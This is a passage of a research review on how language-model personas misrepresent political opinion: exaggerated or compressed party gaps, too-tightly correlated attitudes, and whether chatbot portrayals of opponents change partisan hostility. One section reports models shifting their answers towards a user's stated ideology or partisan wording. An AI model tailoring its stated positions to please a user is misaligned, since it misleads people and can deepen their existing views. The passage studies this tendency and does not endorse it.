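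The third row combines the first two, and a little arithmetic shows how. Take two equally large parties whose averages are 1 point apart, with an SD of 1.5 within each. Each party's average is half a point from the overall average, so

share that party explains = 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.25 / 2.5 = 10%

If only the gap changes, widening by GPT-6.1 Sol's factor of 2.23, the share rises to 36%. If only the SD changes, shrinking to 0.41 of its size, the share rises to 40%. Both changes together raise it to 77%, nearly eight times the original share and close to the 7.56 in the table. If a study reports only how well party predicts the answers, readers can't tell whether the gap is too wide, the SD is too small, or both.

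Suchecki and Florès found a similar combination in Europe, using whole personas instead of party alone. Differences between personas accounted for 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5 mini's. Their figures imply that the remaining variance, among respondents with the same persona, was about a third of the human amount for Gemini and a fifth for GPT-5 mini.

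### Opinions that fit together too well

The last row of Bang and colleagues' table concerns a loss of diversity that can't be detected by checking each question separately. Suppose a survey has ten yes-or-no questions on unrelated subjects, and the public splits evenly on each. If a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict her answer to another, all 1,024 combinations of answers are equally common. If everybody follows a party line on every question, only two combinations are left, and people with mixed views, such as gun enthusiasts who support abortion rights, disappear. Each question still splits evenly, so its variance is unchanged.

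The correlations also change how far apart people are overall. Score each question so that its variance is 1, add up a person's ten answers, and let *r* be the correlation between any two questions. The variance of the total is the ten variances plus ninety covariances:

variance of the total = 10 + 90*r*

When *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the variance rises from 19 to 46 and the SD from 4.4 to 6.8. The public then looks about 1.5 times as spread out from left to right, although opinion on each question is as divided as before. Tight correlation therefore exaggerates how much people differ from left to right and hides all the other ways they differ.

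Simulated publics consist largely of people with consistent ideologies, whereas real people's opinions on different issues are fairly weakly correlated. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that mainly those who follow politics closely have a consistent ideology.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested this on 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, with personas from 28 models. One measure is the share of variance explained by the first principal component, the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variance. In the ten-question example, that share is 19% when *r* is 0.1 and 46% when *r* is 0.4. The other measure uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and 0 when some answer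 is perfectly predictable from the rest.

The personas' attitudes were substantially more tightly connected than people's. When Barrie and Cerina held the persona traits constant, the connections weakened far more among the personas than among the survey's respondents, which suggests that the same few facts about a persona drive all its answers. The personas also overemphasised the main dimension of disagreement and lacked the weaker patterns that people also show.

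This also appears in European data. Suchecki and Florès used data from 28 European countries to calculate how many independent patterns it takes to describe the answers to fifteen questions. Describing people's answers took nearly ten patterns, while describing either model's answers took about five.

Correcting the answers one question at a time doesn't remove the caricature. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers until each question had the same distribution as among people, so every average and standard deviation matched. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were still 1.5 times as correlated as people's for Qwen and 2.4 times for Gemma. Adjusting separately within each party removed the exaggerated gap between the parties, but Gemma's correlations were still about twice the human level.

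Raising the temperature or telling Qwen to avoid party stereotypes lowered the correlations, but mostly by making the answers more random. When the survey's respondents answered again ten days later, they switched sides of the scale in 8% of cases. With these changes, Qwen's personas switched sides in 15% to 18% of cases. A real person with mixed views, by contrast, would give much the same mixture if asked again.

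Bang and colleagues had more success with personas that had fixed quirks, such as being somewhat more conservative on climate than most people who share their politics. These personas switched sides 7% of the time, and their correlations on unrelated issues were 1.1 times the human level. Because the quirks are random, they make the simulated public more realistic but don't make any persona a better match for a particular respondent. The overall pattern of correlations also still differed more from the human pattern than two samples of people differ from each other.

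### When differences shrink

*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, by Sola Kim and three colleagues, found that models tended to understate differences between groups rather than exaggerate them. Six models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3, answered twenty questions about climate change as each of 978 respondents to a national survey from December 2024. The models were given each person's age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, region and religion. They tended to overstate the concern of groups that were less concerned than average and understate that of the most concerned groups. Their answers had 28% less variance than people's, or a standard deviation about 15% lower.

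Some of the shrinkage between groups could come from sampling error in the survey. A small group's average depends partly on who happened to be sampled, and the groups with the lowest averages are disproportionately those whose samples came out low by chance. Even if a model gave every group's true average, it would seem to pull those groups towards the middle. Sampling error can't explain why individual answers vary less, though.

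The results for ideology are more mixed than the overall finding. The researchers compared the models' errors for each ideological group with their errors for moderates, holding the other facts constant. On a scale that seems to run from 0 to 100, the models understated liberals' concern by about 3 points and overstated conservatives' concern by 1 point, relative to moderates, which narrows the gap between the two groups by 4 points. But they understated very liberal people's concern by 2 points and very conservative people's concern by 8 points, which widens the gap between those two groups by 6. The estimates for conservatives and very liberal people could easily be due to chance. The largest estimate is for very conservative people, whose lack of concern the models exaggerated.

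### How one study finds exaggeration and another compression

Changing only the model can reverse the result. With the same profiles and questions, Llama 3 made conservatives too concerned about climate change by 8 points compared with moderates, while GPT-5 made them not concerned enough by 3 points.

A single sentence in the prompt can change how much a model exaggerates partisan feeling. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), personas based on ANES respondents rated how warmly they felt towards the parties. With the full persona, GPT-4o mini exaggerated the difference between respondents' feelings for the two parties. Removing only the statement about partisan feeling brought the difference to the survey's value, and removing more of the political information made it smaller still. The order of the facts also matters. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same 200 profiles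 with the facts in 100 different random orders. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%, depending on the order.

Models may exaggerate partisan differences when a persona includes little besides a party, because they have little else to base their answers on. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, chatbots representing each party were 1.5 points apart on a five-point measure of attitudes to green products, while real partisans were 0.4 apart. The climate study included nine facts in each profile and found mostly compression. But Bang and colleagues' profiles were nearly as detailed and still produced exaggerated gaps, so sparse personas can be only part of the explanation.

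The task may also affect the direction of the error. GPT-4 put the parties near 2 and 6 on many of the ANES scales, whatever the issue. Placing them 4 points apart every time would exaggerate the gap on issues where they really differ by 1 point and understate it where they differ by 5. Nudo and colleagues instead asked for free-text replies of at most 100 characters "according to your profile". Free text has no midpoint to choose, and a slogan is one of the few ways to show a political identity in so little space.

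Two studies can describe the same set of answers in opposite ways. Suppose Democrats and Republicans differ by 20 points in their concern about some problem, young and old people differ by 10 points within each party, and the variance among people of the same age group and party is 300. If all the groups are the same size, the total variance is 10² + 5² + 300 = 425. Suppose also that a model's simulated answers depend on party but not age. Its Democrats and Republicans differ by 30 points, and the variance among people of the same party is 50, so the total variance is 15² + 50 = 275.

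Depending on what they compare, researchers could correctly report that the model exaggerates differences between parties by half, erases differences between age groups, or shows 35% less total variance than people do. This combination is plausible given the heavy reliance on party that Shor and colleagues found, and it could explain some of the conflict between the climate study and the others.

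## Whether models' portrayals of political groups polarise readers

Chatbots could polarise voters through ordinary use, but this depends on four steps: people ask a chatbot about the other party, the chatbot makes that party's supporters look extreme or all alike, people believe it, and they become more hostile. There is fairly strong evidence for the second step, at least under researchers' prompts, but those answers don't harm voters, who never see them. Researchers have studied the other steps much less, and no published experiment appears to test all four together.

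Asking chatbots about politics is still uncommon in the United States. In a Pew survey of 5,273 American adults from October 2026, about half used chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterm elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). A larger share, 15%, get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Neither figure shows how many people ask what the other party's supporters believe. Some people may also see a chatbot's portrayal of those supporters in posts that others wrote with its help.

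### Conversations with a simulated opponent

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* tests the last two steps, belief and hostility. The researchers ran five experiments with 3,960 Democrats and Republicans, using chatbots that played a supporter of the other party. In the table, warmth is participants' rating of the other party's supporters from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Conversation | Comparison | Result |
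|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 608, both parties | 3 minutes on immigration | Bot or human opponent | As unpleasant as 5.1 minutes of thinking about one's own death (bot) or 9.7 minutes (human) |
| Before and after | 500, both parties | 10 minutes on the environment | The same people beforehand | Warmth up by 4.3 points, beliefs more accurate |
| Three groups | 679 Democrats | 10 minutes on the environment | A chatbot debating cats and dogs, or a video game | Warmth of 29.2, compared with 17.0 and 17.1 |
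| Choice | 1,069, both parties | 5 minutes on immigration | The cats-and-dogs chatbot | 67% then chose to talk to a real opponent, compared with 61% |
| Follow-up | 1,104 Democrats | 5 minutes on the environment | The cats-and-dogs chatbot | Warmth 9.8 points higher at once, 1.0 point higher a week later |

The averages in the first row overstate the difference for most people. The medians were 3.0 minutes for the bot and 3.4 for the human, so a minority who strongly dislike talking to opponents account for most of the gap.

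The immediate gain in warmth is the best-supported result. Both comparison groups in the three-group experiment ended with warmth ratings of about 17, so neither chatting to a bot nor ten minutes of distraction can explain the gain. However, the researchers excluded people who, for example, switched browser tabs too often, which left 198 people who had talked to the simulated Republican, compared with 244 and 237 in the other groups. If people who disliked the conversation were more likely to be excluded, the average warmth of those who remained would be too high. The follow-up experiment had more even groups and found a similar immediate effect.

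The gain mostly faded within a week. In the researchers' planned analysis, the remaining gain was 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 2.5), which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An analysis of ranks, which is better suited to the many ratings near zero, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. The researchers didn't test repeated conversations, which would be closer to how people use chatbots.

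The bots' instructions also differed between experiments. In the before-and-after and three-group experiments, the instructions were just to answer as an American consumer who identifies with the party and to talk normally. In the choice and follow-up experiments, they were to acknowledge what is reasonable in the other side's view, admit their own side's mistakes and have a sense of humour. People who ask an ordinary chatbot what Republicans think won't necessarily get answers this likeable. But the simpler prompt also produced a large effect, so the effect didn't depend on the bots being instructed to have these traits.

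The researchers think that the bots worked mainly by contradicting stereotypes, rather than by being friendly. They had GPT-5.4 mini score each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much it contradicted stereotypes of the group the bot represented. The simulated partisans averaged 2.8 and the cats-and-dogs bots 1.3. But under the scoring instructions, any bot that represents no group gets a 1, so much of that difference comes from the instructions themselves.

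In the before-and-after experiment, Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to warm more, with a correlation of 0.22. Among Republicans, the correlation was −0.01, but they still warmed by about 3.5 points, so correcting their beliefs can't fully explain the warming.

### How an exaggerated bot made people more accurate

Only the before-and-after experiment measured beliefs. Participants rated their agreement with six statements about environmentally friendly consumption on a scale from 1 to 5, then guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. The researchers gave the bots the same statements and averaged the five possible answers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

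| Average answer | About Republicans | About Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| The other party's guesses | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| The bot | 3.08 | 4.58 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. The simulated Republican was about 0.65 points less supportive of green consumption than real Republicans. But Democrats' average guess was 1.57 points too low, which put Republicans below the midpoint of the scale when their actual average was above it. A Democrat who believed the bot would still underestimate Republicans' support, but by less than half as much as Democrats did on average before the conversation.

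Republicans had less to learn because their average guess about Democrats was only 0.19 points off. The bot was 0.43 points off in the other direction, so Republicans as a group would have become less accurate by adopting its position.

Individual Republicans could still benefit, because their guesses were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Before the conversation, the average size of an individual error was 0.70 points for Republicans and 1.68 for Democrats. If everyone had adopted the bot's position, these errors would have shrunk by about 0.3 and 1.0 points. They actually shrank by 0.16 and 0.63, to 0.54 and 1.05. People in both parties therefore got roughly three-fifths of the improvement they would have got by copying the bot.

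This experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have another cause. Democrats who simply moved their second guess towards the middle of the scale would also have become more accurate. The researchers urge more caution about the gains in accuracy than about those in warmth.

### A typical opponent and a varied party

Participants in the study guessed how one typical opponent would answer, so the results can't show whether they came to see the other party as more varied or more uniform. Before the conversations, the standard deviation across participants was 1.03 points for Democrats' guesses about Republicans and 0.93 points for Republicans' guesses about Democrats.

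If many people consult bots that give much the same answers, those people's guesses about Republicans should become more alike, even if each person still pictures a wide range of Republicans. Someone who talks to a single simulated Republican might also conclude that the rest are much like it. Dias and colleagues found that perceiving less diversity goes with more hostility, so a conversation could correct someone's guess about the average Republican and still leave the harmful impression that Republicans are all much alike.

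A correction can have some benefit even if it doesn't show how much a group's members differ. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, 483 partisans guessed how much the other party supports political violence and undemocratic practices. One group then saw the true average, another saw the average and the range of the middle 75% of answers, and a third saw the average and every individual answer. A control group saw no data. Participants then stated their own support for the same actions.

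Seeing only the average lowered participants' own support compared with the control group. Seeing every answer lowered it at least as much, and those participants later recalled the data most accurately. Seeing the range was the least effective, although it also conveyed diversity. Describing the other party without any spread can therefore reduce extremism, and adding the spread may help or hinder, depending on how people read it. However, the participants saw real survey data, and a chatbot's average may be wrong.

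### Political discussion after ChatGPT's release

The evidence from everyday use looks less encouraging at first. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments from the largest political forum on Reddit. They conclude that after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, liberal authors' comments became more liberal, conservative authors' comments became more conservative, and hostility declined.

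They measured each comment's slant by its use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans favoured in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices". The scale runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). They classed commenters as liberal, neutral or conservative by their average slant between June and December 2021.

To separate ChatGPT's effect from seasonal changes, they used a difference-in-differences design. This takes the change from autumn to winter in the year of the release and subtracts the same change a year earlier. For liberal authors the result was −0.0030, and for conservative authors it was +0.0026, so the two groups seem to have moved apart. The published coefficients also give the average slant in each period, relative to autumn 2021:

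| Period | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 to February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September to November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022 to February 2023, after the release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

The groups hardly moved when ChatGPT came out. Liberals became 0.0001 more liberal, and conservatives became 0.0003 less conservative. Nearly all of the estimated polarisation comes from the year before, when the two groups moved towards each other. The estimate depends on the assumption that this convergence was seasonal and would have happened again without ChatGPT.

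Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation for the convergence. Suppose someone with no consistent slant happened to write a lot about gun violence in autumn 2021. The researchers would classify her as liberal, and when she went back to her usual subjects, she would seem to have moved to the right. Authors classified as conservative would seem to move left for the same reason. This shift would happen only once, straight after the period the researchers used for classification. That period includes the whole of the table's first row. The other three rows are fairly close to one another, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

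Other results are also consistent with regression to the mean. The estimated effect was about four times as large among less active authors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to heavier use of ChatGPT. But an average based on fewer comments is also noisier, so regression to the mean would be stronger. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out six months or a year earlier, they found the two groups converging. They take this as evidence against a general trend towards polarisation, but regression to the mean would also produce convergence.

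The fall in hostility is harder to dismiss, because it did happen in the winter of the release. Hostility, measured by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", fell by about 0.004 for both groups, compared with almost no change the winter before. The fall was tiny, about 3% of the standard deviation across comments. It was larger among the most active authors, whose writing showed little sign of help from a language model. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite machine-written comments changed the tone of the whole forum. The end of the midterm campaign, three weeks before the release, could also have calmed people down.

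The study also cannot reliably show which comments were written with a language model's help. It used a detector that estimates the probability that a person wrote a comment. Three of the four periods came before ChatGPT existed, yet the median comment got a probability of only 16.5%. Wang and colleagues classed the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as model-assisted, and found that such replies shifted towards the stance of the post they answered. If people wrote many of those comments without a model, the shift may reflect a certain style of writing more than the use of chatbots.

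### Models that lean towards the user

Direct tests give better evidence that models adapt to the views they encounter. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, about ten contentious topics. In one condition, a short biography of the user came before a multiple-choice question from a national election survey. The user's ideology, race, gender, age and education varied between biographies.

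Every model with enough usable answers gave more liberal answers to users described as liberal than to users described as conservative. The gap ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Other characteristics, such as age and gender, had much smaller effects.

Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". Across the topics, changing such terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that prefers the wording. It reversed which side the model supported in 17% of comparisons for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4% for the other three.

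This could polarise users in a different way, without teaching them anything false about the other party. A conservative and a liberal could each have their own position confirmed and become more certain of it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't test whether that happens. They used single questions rather than long conversations, and they asked the model for its position rather than asking it to describe the other side's beliefs.

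If models also adapted those descriptions to the user, liberals and conservatives would get different descriptions of Republicans. People's views of Republicans would then vary more, whereas giving everyone the same description would make them vary less. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### When exaggeration would do harm

Researchers have shown that models can exaggerate political differences and that they lean towards a user's views, but it is still an inference that either tendency makes users more hostile. In the synthetic contact experiments, people became warmer towards the other party after talking to an exaggerated version of its supporters. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing a stereotyped portrayal, because some of their participants talked to bots that behaved as expected, either an opponent who disagreed or an ally who agreed. But the researchers varied whether the bots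 agreed with the participant, not how extreme or uniform the bots made the party look.

The synthetic contact study also focused on a subject where even an exaggerated bot could easily help, because Democrats were very wrong about Republicans and green consumption. People's average guesses on other subjects are often much more accurate. On the ANES items, for example, GPT-4 exaggerated the gap between the parties far more than people did.

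Someone who adopted GPT-4's placements might not become any less accurate. People's guesses on those items vary so much that a typical individual error was probably around 1.2 points, about the same as GPT-4's. But people's errors partly cancel out, while nearly all of GPT-4's exaggerate the gap between the parties. If everyone adopted its placements, the average perceived gap would more than double. People who think their average opponent is more extreme also tend to feel colder towards the other party, so hostility could plausibly rise even if individual accuracy stayed about the same on average.
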